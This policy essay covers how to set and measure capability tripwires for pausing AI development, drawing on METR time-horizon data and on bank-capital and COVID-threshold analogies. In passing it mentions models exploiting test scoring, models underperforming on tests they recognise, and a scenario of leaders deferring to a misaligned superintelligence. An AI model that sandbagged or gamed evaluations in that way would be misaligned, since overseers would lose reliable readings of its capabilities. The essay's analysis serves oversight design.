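Respondents agreed much more about the process than about the level. They wanted thresholds set by panels that include governments, companies and the public, and checked by accredited outsiders. Reasoning from threat scenarios was the most popular way to justify a capability threshold. For risk thresholds, cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion and borrowing from other industries were about equally popular, and none had strong support.

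Support for a pause depended on the wording. The statement that capability thresholds should determine whether to pause divided respondents more than almost any other. Respondents were more favourable to a pause as a fallback when safeguards fail, and more favourable still to one at a red line. The survey is two years old and had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea.

### How uncertain the readings are

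*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. The interval is wide because the test had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that the choice of tasks is the largest source of error in time horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7. The curve that METR fits to the results can also lower a model's horizon when its results improve. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon fell to 9 hours, because without the failures on short tasks the curve dropped more steeply on long ones.

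The human times behind the scale are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that if these times were systematically off by as much as two people usually differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out when they are compared. A tripwire on the speed of progress would therefore be less sensitive to this kind of error than one on the level of capability.

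Evaluators can also get a low reading by putting too little effort into the test. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose the software tools that suit each model, run every task six times and check that the model could write enough text to finish. Skimping on any of this tends to make a model look weaker than it is. Cheating tends to make it look stronger, so reviewers also look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring.

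Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model's ECI score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that these intervals measure a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores are fixed by definition. A model's score can shift without a retest when Epoch adds other models or benchmarks, so a rule should state which edition of the index applies.

When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to its *Epoch AI* page. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which converts to 18 points and implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The ECI combines many tests, so its own random error may be smaller.

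Distances on these scales are less reliable than rankings, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A designer who sets a threshold "one doubling below the danger" can't be sure how large that margin is.

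### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold and a proposed replacement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, sets a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, at which the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

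Critics argue that both conditions come too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI wouldn't have to stop until AI had delivered two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress. They also object that the framework doesn't define a superhuman research scientist or say how to compare one generation of models with another. They want an independent body to order a halt when a model's 50% time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference accepts.

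The objection about timing looks right. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, and expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. OpenAI's first condition describes a very similar capability, so it would give little or no warning before such AI arrives. The second condition would be hard to establish in time, because if an estimate of five times had the same relative error as METR's, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 to 7.5. OpenAI's framework does have a lower level, "High", that calls for stronger security earlier.

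The two-month threshold is easier for outsiders to check, but it may be too late. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, roughly three doublings from a 40-hour week, so a model would reach the threshold around October 2027. In the simplest extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues, automated researchers arrive in July or September. If "two months" meant calendar time (1,460 hours) instead of working time, the halt would come in mid-2028.

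Measurement error makes the date even less certain. With an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, a model measured at exactly two months might have passed the threshold nine months earlier, or might still be four months short of it. Cotra also doubts that two-month projects are much harder than two-week ones, because long projects usually break down into shorter pieces. A team of AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to make progress on projects of any length.

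On the other hand, some evidence suggests that the threshold would fire too early. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although they lead Epoch AI's index.

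Still, if METR is right, research at Anthropic has sped up despite these weaknesses, so a model can evidently accelerate AI development without being a good employee. The critics' proposal improves on OpenAI's threshold mainly by naming an indicator and an outside judge. The critics concede that the two-month figure is somewhat arbitrary and may be too permissive, and the forecasts suggest that it is.

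### False alarms from repeated readings

A tripwire that is unlikely to fire by mistake on any one reading can still be likely to do so over a year. Suppose a model's true score stays 5 points below the threshold and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 4. Each reading has an 11% chance of being above the threshold. If evaluators measure monthly and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.894¹², or about 74%.

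Evaluators can reduce false alarms by taking a second reading, but the result depends on how they combine the two.

| Rule | False alarm, true score 5 points below | Miss, true score 5 points above |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above the threshold | 11% | 11% |
| Both of two readings above it | 1% | 20% |
| Either of two readings above it | 20% | 1% |
| Average of two readings above it | 4% | 4% |

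Requiring two consecutive monthly readings above the threshold cuts the chance of a false alarm over the year from 74% to 11%, but the tripwire can't be triggered until the second month. Averaging the two readings is better if false alarms and misses matter equally, and letting either reading trigger the response is better if a miss would be catastrophic.

All these figures assume that each reading's error is independent of the last. With AI tests it usually isn't, because every reading uses the same tasks, human completion times and software. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and its time-horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. Repeating the test before then would have repeated the mistake. If two readings share half of the variance in their errors, requiring both to cross the threshold gives a false alarm about 3.5% of the time instead of 1%. If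 they share all of it, the second reading adds nothing and the rate stays at 11%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved to a new set of tasks in January, the estimates for the 14 models it retested mostly stayed within their old intervals. This suggests that the estimates don't depend heavily on the choice of tasks, but both sets used the same approach, so a different kind of test makes a better second measurement. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a small pilot on a single task, but its errors are mostly unrelated to those in the time-horizon estimates.

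A designer can also make each reading more precise near the threshold. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty covers a wide range of ability but has few questions at any one level. A tripwire only has to distinguish models just below the threshold from models just above it, so most of its questions should be close to the threshold in difficulty.

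The benchmarks in Epoch's index show how much it could help to build a test around one threshold. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI but about 35 more on WeirdML. If each test had 100 independent questions and the model was scoring about 50%, chance alone would produce an error of about 1 index point with ARC-AGI and 2.5 with WeirdML. However, a test built around one threshold becomes much less useful if the threshold moves.

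### Germany's emergency brake

During epidemics, laboratories and health offices reported fewer cases at weekends, so a rule that used daily counts might have closed shops on Thursday and reopened them on Monday. Most authorities therefore used seven-day totals or averages, which always include every day of the week.

Germany's federal "emergency brake" of April 2021 set separate conditions for starting and stopping restrictions, which included limits on private meetings, a night-time curfew and the closure of many businesses. Restrictions began in a district two days after its seven-day total of new cases had been above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row, and ended two days after the total had been below 100 for five working days in a row. Without the requirement for consecutive days, a district close to the threshold would have kept switching restrictions on and off.

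Random variation mattered most in small districts. In a district of 35,000 people, a rate of 100 per 100,000 means only 35 cases a week. Chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 6 cases, or 17 per 100,000, and outbreaks in a single school or factory increase the variation. Waiting for three days helped less than it might seem, because three consecutive seven-day totals share five days of reports.

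It is hard to tell whether the brake reduced infections. National case numbers peaked around the time the law took effect and then fell quickly, but vaccination was speeding up and the weather was getting warmer. Most districts were above the threshold at the start, leaving few below it for comparison. Statisticians at the University of Munich found no direct connection between the brake and the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law that November, but it considered whether lawmakers had reasonable grounds for the restrictions when they passed them, not whether the restrictions had worked.

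For AI, separate conditions for imposing and relaxing limits suit an indicator that can fall as well as rise. A regulator might slow research when two quarterly estimates of the speed of progress are more than twice the old speed, and relax the limits only after four estimates are below 1.5 times the old speed. A capability score won't fall during a pause, because the model doesn't become less capable, so a pause triggered by such a score would need a release rule based on safeguards.

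### Who has to prove what

Some readings will be unclear even when evaluators work carefully, so the rule has to specify what happens then. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and the measurements are as uncertain as those for Opus 4.6. If a company must show that its model is below the threshold, the tripwire fires once the best estimate passes about 7 hours. If a regulator must show that the model is above it, the tripwire doesn't fire until the estimate reaches about 91 hours. At the current rate of progress, those two points are 13 months apart, whereas doubling the threshold would delay the response by less than four months.

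AI companies have sometimes accepted the burden of proving their models safe. OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra protections because it could not rule out that they would help people make biological weapons, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also released models with added safeguards in 2025, without firm proof that the models were dangerous. But these companies could still sell their models, and they would probably demand much stronger evidence before accepting a halt.

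A company that has to prove its model safe will want better tests, because a narrower interval lets it continue for longer, whereas it gains from vague results if the regulator has to prove danger. But a test with too few hard tasks can't rule out danger in any strong model, so putting the burden on companies risks triggering the response at every release until someone builds a better test.

As a compromise, an unclear reading could trigger a short hold while evaluators run a different kind of test. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, so the hold would need to last at least that long. The company would carry the burden during the hold, and whoever writes the rule would have to specify who carries it afterwards if the second test is also unclear.

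Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows why someone must be responsible for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which falls inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already crossed it, while Anthropic's November declaration rested partly on forecasts. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had examined the question in September when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, but its agreement with Anthropic did not include verifying whether the company complied with its thresholds.

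## Allowing for delay

Even a well-measured tripwire can fire too late. It takes time for a danger to show up in the indicator, for someone to publish the figure, for decision-makers to act on it, and for the response to take effect. The danger keeps growing during these delays, so the threshold has to be lower than the level people fear.

| Delay | Bank capital buffer | Epidemic restrictions | AI pause or slowdown |
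|---|---|---|---|
| From danger to signal | Usually none: the credit-to-GDP gap tends to rise years before a crisis | A week or more from infection to hospital admission | Up to the interval between tests, such as three months |
| From signal to published figure | Two to six months after the quarter ends | About a day at best, weeks at worst | One to two weeks for a time horizon, months for a trial with human novices |
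| From figure to decision | Up to three months | Days | No standard period |
| From decision to effect | Up to 12 months for an increase | Days for the restrictions, then a week or more before admissions fall | Hours to stop a training run, if nobody contests the order |

Capital buffers are the slowest to take effect. National statisticians usually publish a quarter's credit and GDP figures two to four months after it ends, and the BIS takes closer to six months to publish its international series. Authorities review the buffer once a quarter, and the banks' notice period starts only after that review.

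If Britain had followed the Basel formula before 2007, banks would have entered the crisis that summer with a buffer of about 1.3%. Officials would have announced that buffer a year earlier, using figures from the start of 2006. By the summer of 2007 the formula called for the full 2.5%, so despite three years' warning, banks would have held only about half the recommended buffer. Prompt corrective action, the American rule that makes supervisors step in as a bank's capital falls, was also triggered late in that crisis, because banks report losses slowly.

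### Austin's hospital thresholds

Austin, Texas, ordered people to stay at home on 24 March 2020, partly because of the modelling in *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*. The paper projected that a two-week delay would bring the peak in demand forward by four weeks and leave intensive care units (ICUs) short of beds. Texas began reopening on 1 May, and the city's leaders wanted to know when they would have to close again.

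In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) looked for the threshold that would require the fewest days of lockdown while keeping COVID-19 patients within the area's 3,240 beds. They chose daily hospital admissions as the indicator because case counts depended on how many tests were available and deaths came too late.

Their simulation followed people of different ages and health risks through infection, recovery, hospital and death. Compared with its level before schools closed, transmission was 90% lower in lockdown and 40% lower otherwise. The researchers searched for the best threshold and checked it on 300 simulated epidemics, each with different random outcomes.

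The best rule started a lockdown when the seven-day average of hospital admissions passed 80 a day, a threshold that rose to 215 in October 2020. The lockdown ended once the average was back below the threshold and patients filled less than 60% of the beds. This led to a total of about 135 days of lockdown by September 2021. A threshold of 50 admissions would also have protected the hospitals, but it would have required more than 150 extra days of lockdown.

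These numbers depended heavily on the assumption that people at high risk would cut their exposure by 95% for more than a year. If they cut it by only 80%, the best thresholds fell to 30 and then 110 admissions, lockdowns lasted about 350 days, and expected deaths rose from about 2,900 to 6,500. Even 2,900 deaths is high, because the aim was to keep hospitals working rather than to prevent as many deaths as possible.

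The system that Austin adopted on 13 May 2020 had intermediate stages. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-stage version designed around the area's 331 ICU beds for COVID-19 patients, which would run out before its 1,500 hospital beds did. The hospitals had lowered their estimate of total beds since the earlier study. The researchers treated a day in each stage as ten times as costly as a day in the stage below, and required at least 95% of simulations to stay within ICU capacity. The resulting thresholds were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. The researchers compared these thresholds with four alternatives.

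| Policy | Threshold for the strictest stage | Median days in that stage | Chance of running out of ICU beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, designed around ICU beds | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, designed around ICU beds | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, designed around all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| Based on France's system | COVID-19 patients in 60% of ICU beds | 39 | 38% |
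| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The French thresholds did worse than Austin's on both counts. By the time patients have filled 60% of the ICU beds, many more people are already infected, so the lockdown comes too late and then has to last longer. The comparison is a little unfair to France, because its real system also used case numbers.

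In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of ICU beds for COVID-19 patients from 331 to 200, because other patients needed beds and staff were short. The modellers therefore lowered the thresholds for the two strictest stages. Austin entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of ICU patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. With the old thresholds, the city would probably have run out of beds. The strictest stage lasted 48 days, much longer than the 14 days the modellers had estimated as typical when they assumed 331 beds.

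By late March 2021, Austin's county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the alert system. But Austin differs from the rest of Texas in other ways, and its mayor co-wrote the paper.

The Delta variant was a harder test. The City of Austin reported that average admissions rose from 9 a day on 4 July 2021 to 67 on 4 August, doubling about every 11 days. KVUE's *Austin is in Stage 5. What does that mean?* put the threshold for Stage 5, the highest stage, at 50 to 90 admissions a day by then, depending on how fast they were rising. The average reached 50 on about 30 July, when Austin Public Health (2021) warned that 11 counties with 2.3 million people had 16 staffed ICU beds available. Officials liked to confirm a trend before changing stage, and they declared Stage 5 several days later.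 At that rate of growth, admissions rise by more than a third in five days.

The declaration also had little force. Austin Monitor's *Austin area moves to stage 5 risk* (2021) reports that the governor had barred local governments from requiring masks or vaccination, so Austin could only recommend them. The delay between decision and effect now depended on how quickly residents followed the advice.

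### Germany's incomplete hospital figures

Austin's indicator worked partly because hospitals reported admissions promptly. Germany used case numbers for its emergency brake in spring 2021, but switched in November to the seven-day hospitalisation incidence, the number of hospitalised COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people. Measures were to become stricter at values of 3, 6 and 9.

German officials counted each hospital patient under the date when a health office registered the positive test, not the date of admission. Someone who tested positive on Monday and entered hospital ten days later raised Monday's figure long after it was published. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* quotes the official defence of this definition as a compromise between timeliness and data quality.

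In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (2023), Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues found that the first published value included 50% to 60% of the patients eventually counted, rising to about 85% after two weeks. But officials applied the thresholds to the first value and ignored later corrections, so when that value was 3, the true figure was usually 5 or 6.

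The shortfall varied between states, so lawmakers could not have corrected for it just by setting lower thresholds, as they could have with a constant one. Bremen's first figures were more than 75% complete and Saxony's less than 50%, so a reading of 3 meant a true value below 4 in Bremen but above 6, the next threshold, in Saxony. Delays also tended to grow when hospitals were busiest. The figures for the latest days were always the least complete, so the epidemic could seem to be shrinking while it grew.

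Statisticians can correct for late reports by nowcasting, which means estimating today's final figure from today's incomplete one. In the simplest method, if recent first values were 55% complete, a reading of 3 becomes 3 / 0.55, or about 5.5. Wolffram and colleagues compared eight methods, each run daily by an independent team from November 2021 to April 2022. Together, the methods removed much of the error. Most teams underestimated how many reports would arrive very late, so their estimates were still slightly low, and nearly all the teams were too confident. An average of the eight methods gave the best estimates for the most recent days, which matter most to someone deciding whether to act.

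Nowcasting would have been a better basis for Germany's thresholds, though a business facing closure could then have disputed the statistical model as well as the law. Evaluators could similarly record how much an AI model's score rises in the months after its first test, as people find better ways to use it, and use that to correct the next model's first score.

### How long an AI response would take

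METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the things companies' frameworks specify. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, called for tests at least every three months. On that schedule, if a model became dangerous the day after a test, the company might not find out for three months.

The tests may also take longer as models improve. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as those that appear when many agents work together or a model works on a long task.

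A tripwire tied to public release would trigger even later. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared Anthropic's internal and public models between late February and late September 2026, counting each internal model from the date most employees could use it. The internal models scored on average about 5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI, equivalent to about nine weeks of progress at the recent rate. Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research, which would remove this delay but could encourage them to release models sooner.

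*Beware delaying public deployment* uses the scenario *AI 2027* to illustrate the problem. In the scenario, AI fully automates AI research in late 2027, and by December company and government leaders are deferring to a misaligned superintelligence. A government that waited for the public release of an AI able to take over would have acted too late.

Stopping a training run is technically easy. Engineers save copies of the model during training, so they can halt within minutes and resume later from the last copy. Ending internal use is also quick because the company controls the servers, but it interrupts everyone who works with the model.

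Getting the authority to order a halt could take much longer. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to pace development, and could set this up quickly. A reader replied that no law allows this and that Congress would take too long to pass one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. But taking a model away from customers is different from stopping a company's research, and a company could challenge such an order in court. Passing a law in advance that settles the powers and the appeal procedure would probably save more time than a faster test.

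### How far below the danger to set the threshold

A stricter response may not make up for a late one. Runge, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, simulated epidemics in Chicago and found that acting seven days late raised the chance of running out of ICU beds by 10% to 60%, an increase that stronger restrictions could not offset. The threshold therefore has to allow for delay from the start.

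The safety margin should equal the growth expected over the whole delay. For an indicator that doubles at a steady rate, this means

threshold = dangerous level × 2^(−delay / doubling time)

Suppose a company tests its models every three months, an outside evaluator needs two weeks, and the decider needs another two. The total delay can then reach four months. If the indicator doubles every four months, the threshold should be half the dangerous level. If it doubles every two months, it can double twice during the delay, so the threshold should be a quarter of the dangerous level.

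On a scale where models gain points steadily, the threshold should be below the danger level by the number of points models gain during the delay. At 29 ECI points a year, a four-month delay requires a threshold about 10 points below the danger level. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and the danger began at 330 hours, the same delay would require a threshold of about 150 hours. The threshold needs to be lower still to allow for measurement error.

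A tripwire with a safety margin is meant to trigger before a model becomes dangerous. When it does, the company can truthfully say that its model is safe, so the rule should include from the start the reason for setting the threshold so low.

Shortening the delay lets companies go further before they have to stop. If the company in the example tested every new model before using it, the total delay would fall from four months to one. With a four-month doubling time, the threshold could then rise from 50% to 84% of the dangerous level. This is another argument for a waiting period before internal use, if it lasts long enough. Anthropic's 14 days might be just long enough for a METR evaluation but would leave little or no time to act on the result. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would leave at least six weeks.

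### When progress speeds up

A fixed margin is right only for the growth rate its designer assumed. Suppose an indicator doubles every four months, and the threshold is set at half the dangerous level to allow for a four-month delay. If the indicator starts doubling every two months, it reaches the dangerous level halfway through the delay and is at twice that level when the response begins.

Growth in time horizons has already sped up by about this much. A four-month delay required a threshold at 69% of the dangerous level at the growth rate before 2024, and at 46% at the rate of early 2026. If AI is speeding up AI research, as METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest, a margin based on past growth will keep turning out too small.

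Epidemic modellers found the same effect. In Runge and colleagues' simulations, when transmission rose by 71%, officials had to act before COVID-19 patients filled more than 60% of available ICU beds. When it rose by 126%, they had to act before that share passed 40%, even with stronger measures.

Officials can also respond to faster growth by acting faster. *Critical Thresholds in Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Epidemic Control* (2025) estimates that contact tracers in Shenzhen, China, had 26 hours to contain the Delta variant but only 13 for Omicron. Tracing took 17 hours in 2021, fast enough for Delta but not Omicron, and 11 hours by 2022. Shenzhen also locked down for a week in March 2022, so quicker tracing doesn't fully explain the city's success. AI companies could test more often and agree on emergency procedures, but they can't shorten a month-long human trial indefinitely.

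Another option is to recalculate the threshold as growth changes. Austin's range of 50 to 90 admissions was a rough version of this. But an estimate of growth describes the past few months, so it is too low while growth is accelerating. It is also noisy, and a company close to the threshold will dispute it. The rule could fix the formula in advance and use the fastest growth rate that evaluators consider plausible. Suppose a delay used to cover one doubling, and growth then sped up by METR's range for Anthropic of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold would be 41% of the dangerous level if growth were 1.3 times as fast, and 12.5% if it were 3 times as fast.

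### Breakout time

Some advocates of an AI pause would define the threshold by the time left before someone could reach a dangerous level. They borrow the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The agreement aimed to keep Iran's at a year or more so that other governments could detect an attempt and respond.

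For AI, the dangerous level might be full recursive self-improvement or the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack. The breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to reach that level, starting from the best permitted models. The proposal calls for at least two to three years, so that at least one year remains even if the estimate is badly wrong, since progress in AI is harder to predict than uranium enrichment.

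This definition builds the safety margin into the threshold. If someone leaks a more efficient training method, breakout time shrinks, and the authority lowers the permitted capability level or the number of chips anyone may hold. The definition also accounts for the fact that a better model can help build the next one, which a fixed margin below the danger does not.

But the target of a two-year breakout time may already be out of reach without strict limits on chips. The proposal would have companies destroy the weights of some of their best models, including GPT-6, though nobody can recall models whose weights are already public. It estimates that the best public models are six to eight months behind the leading ones, and that full recursive self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace. Even if every stronger model were destroyed, a team starting from the public models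 at the same pace would need only about 18 to 32 months.

Breakout time is also a forecast, and nobody can measure it directly. Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, whereas inspectors of AI development could count chips but would have to guess at the algorithms. A single assumption moved ronbodkin's forecast by 20 months, enough to use up most of a two-year margin. The time is also useful only if someone notices the attempt, and many existing AI chips are not closely monitored.

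The agreement with Iran avoided arguments over forecasts by setting limits in physical terms. Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years and keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched material for 15. Negotiators had worked out in advance which limits would keep breakout time at about a year. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise use breakout time to choose a capability threshold and a cap on chips that inspectors can check, with a fixed date for revising both.

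## Making the indicator hard to game

An indicator can work well for years and then fail once a high reading costs somebody money. People now usually state this problem, known as Goodhart's law, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed in 1975 that statistical relationships tended to break down when officials used them to control the economy.

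No single bank can do much to change the credit-to-GDP gap, but a frontier AI company takes most of the measurements of its own models and could lose months of work if the results were too high. It could, often without lying, keep a model just under the threshold, choose when or what to measure, relabel its capability research, or withhold bad results.

### Staying just under the line

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that were very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, nearly the same chip with its data exchange slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. Selling the A800 to China was legal until the government changed the rule a year later.

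A limit on training compute can be gamed in similar ways. A developer subject to a limit of 10²⁶ operations could stop at 9 × 10²⁵. It could also train a large model for internal use and then train a smaller one on its outputs, which would give the smaller model much of the larger one's ability with far less compute of its own. California's law closes one loophole by counting later fine-tuning towards a model's total. But a rule that counted all the compute behind a model would have to specify how much of the larger model's training to include.

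To detect whether people adjust their incomes to stay below a tax threshold, economists look for an unusual number of incomes just under it. This works with millions of taxpayers, but not with a handful of frontier models a year. Training is also becoming more efficient, so a model just under a pause threshold doesn't show that its developer was trying to avoid a pause.

A company's temptation to game an indicator depends on how much it gains by staying under the threshold. The Basel formula raises the capital buffer linearly with the credit gap, so a gap that is 0.1 points lower reduces the capital a bank must hold by only 0.03% of its risk-weighted assets. The rules for the world's biggest banks raise requirements in much larger steps, and those banks responded by trying to stay below the thresholds.

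### Choosing when or what to measure

Banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide must hold extra capital. Regulators score each bank's importance from its year-end balance sheet and sort the scores into buckets. Moving up a bucket raises the requirement by 0.5% to 1% of risk-weighted assets, or $2 billion to $4 billion for a bank with $400 billion of such assets.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, followed 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. They reasoned that if the rules made banks shrink in December, those close to the edge of a bucket would shrink the most, and only after the rules took effect in 2016. They found this pattern in derivatives that banks trade directly with each other and with customers. The rules accounted for about half of the year-end fall in these contracts, roughly €30 trillion in face value. They also cite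 an estimate that year-end shrinking lowered requirements for up to 13 EU banks between 2014 and 2020, and kept three of them off the list of systemically important banks altogether.

The ECB explains that banks' systemic importance scores are relative, so a change in one bank's balance sheet alters the other banks' scores. If its rivals shrink in December, a bank that does nothing can look more important. An AI index that compares each company with the rest of the industry would have the same flaw.

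Banks gained even more from choosing what to measure. Before 2007, a German bank's required capital depended on the broad categories its loans fell into. New Basel rules then let large banks estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own models, and those estimates determined how much capital they needed. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years one bank's estimate for a firm might determine that bank's required capital while another bank's estimate for the same firm had no such effect.

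Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared pairs of risk estimates for the same firm in the same year, where only one of the two determined how much capital a bank needed. The estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. The understatement was worse at banks that were short of capital. Interest rates on the loans with the lower estimates were no lower, and on average were higher, so the banks probably knew how risky the loans were. If required capital had followed actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more, an increase of 76%.

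Banks' default estimates for existing loans barely changed when the new rules began to apply to them, so bankers don't seem to have gone back and lowered them. But the banks underestimated default rates by about a percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible. Still, required capital came out too low even though supervisors had approved every model. An AI company that designs its own tests could get the same result without any dishonest employees if its staff choose the convenient option whenever they are in doubt.

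In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on a blunt remedy called the output floor. A bank may keep using its own models, but its risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives $400 billion and the bank's models give $240 billion, the bank must use $290 billion. This limits how much a bank can gain from models that understate its risk, but it also penalises a bank whose loans really are as safe as its models estimate.

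Nine years later the floor is only partly in force. The EU began phasing it in during 2025, and it is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some relief until the end of 2032. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) puts the eventual rise in EU banks' risk charges at 8% on average. The United States has rejected the floor, which leaves the EU with hard decisions (Wilkes, 2026, *Europe’s next chore*). France's bank supervisor wants permanent changes, but Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). By December a senior French official was arguing that repairs to the banks' models had already dealt with the problem (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). If the repairs worked, they weaken the case for the floor, but they may have worked partly because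 banks knew the floor was coming.

In an epidemic, the number of reported cases depends on how hard officials look for them. A district that finds 60% of its infections and reports 120 cases per 100,000 people would report only 90 if it found 45%. Under Germany's emergency brake, that could have been enough to lift the restrictions. President Trump told a rally in June 2020 that he had asked for testing to slow down because more tests found more cases, though his staff said he was joking. Officials can guard against this by also publishing the share of tests that are positive, which usually rises when there is too little testing, or by using hospital admissions instead, as Austin did.

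AI companies have so far had the opposite temptation, to raise their benchmark scores, because high scores attract customers. Scores can be too high by accident if test questions get into the training data (contamination). In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems to match a popular test of school mathematics, and some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, though the leading models lost little. Companies can also choose which results to show. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular chatbot ranking, where it came second. When the version Meta had released to the public was ranked later, it came 32nd.

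A tripwire would reverse the incentive to score high, because a company that wants to continue development would prefer a low score. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points, and a company tests its model ten times and reports only the lowest result. If the errors are independent, the reported score will be about 6 points too low on average. Evaluators can prevent this by making the company register every test before running it and report every result. Models may also underperform on tests they recognise.

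Few companies want to advertise a weak product, so they have some reason not to score low on purpose when testing a public model. An internal model has no customers, so a low score doesn't hurt sales. A tripwire on internal use therefore needs stronger protection against deliberately low scores than one on public release.

### Relabelling capability research

If a government caps the compute a company may use for capability research, the company can either do less of that research or call some of it safety work. The label is often debatable, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and a tool that removes dangerous material from training data may improve the rest of the data too.

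Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the slowdown should hold even if companies reframe their work to escape the definition, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition that lets companies spend the rest of their compute on safety and give outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

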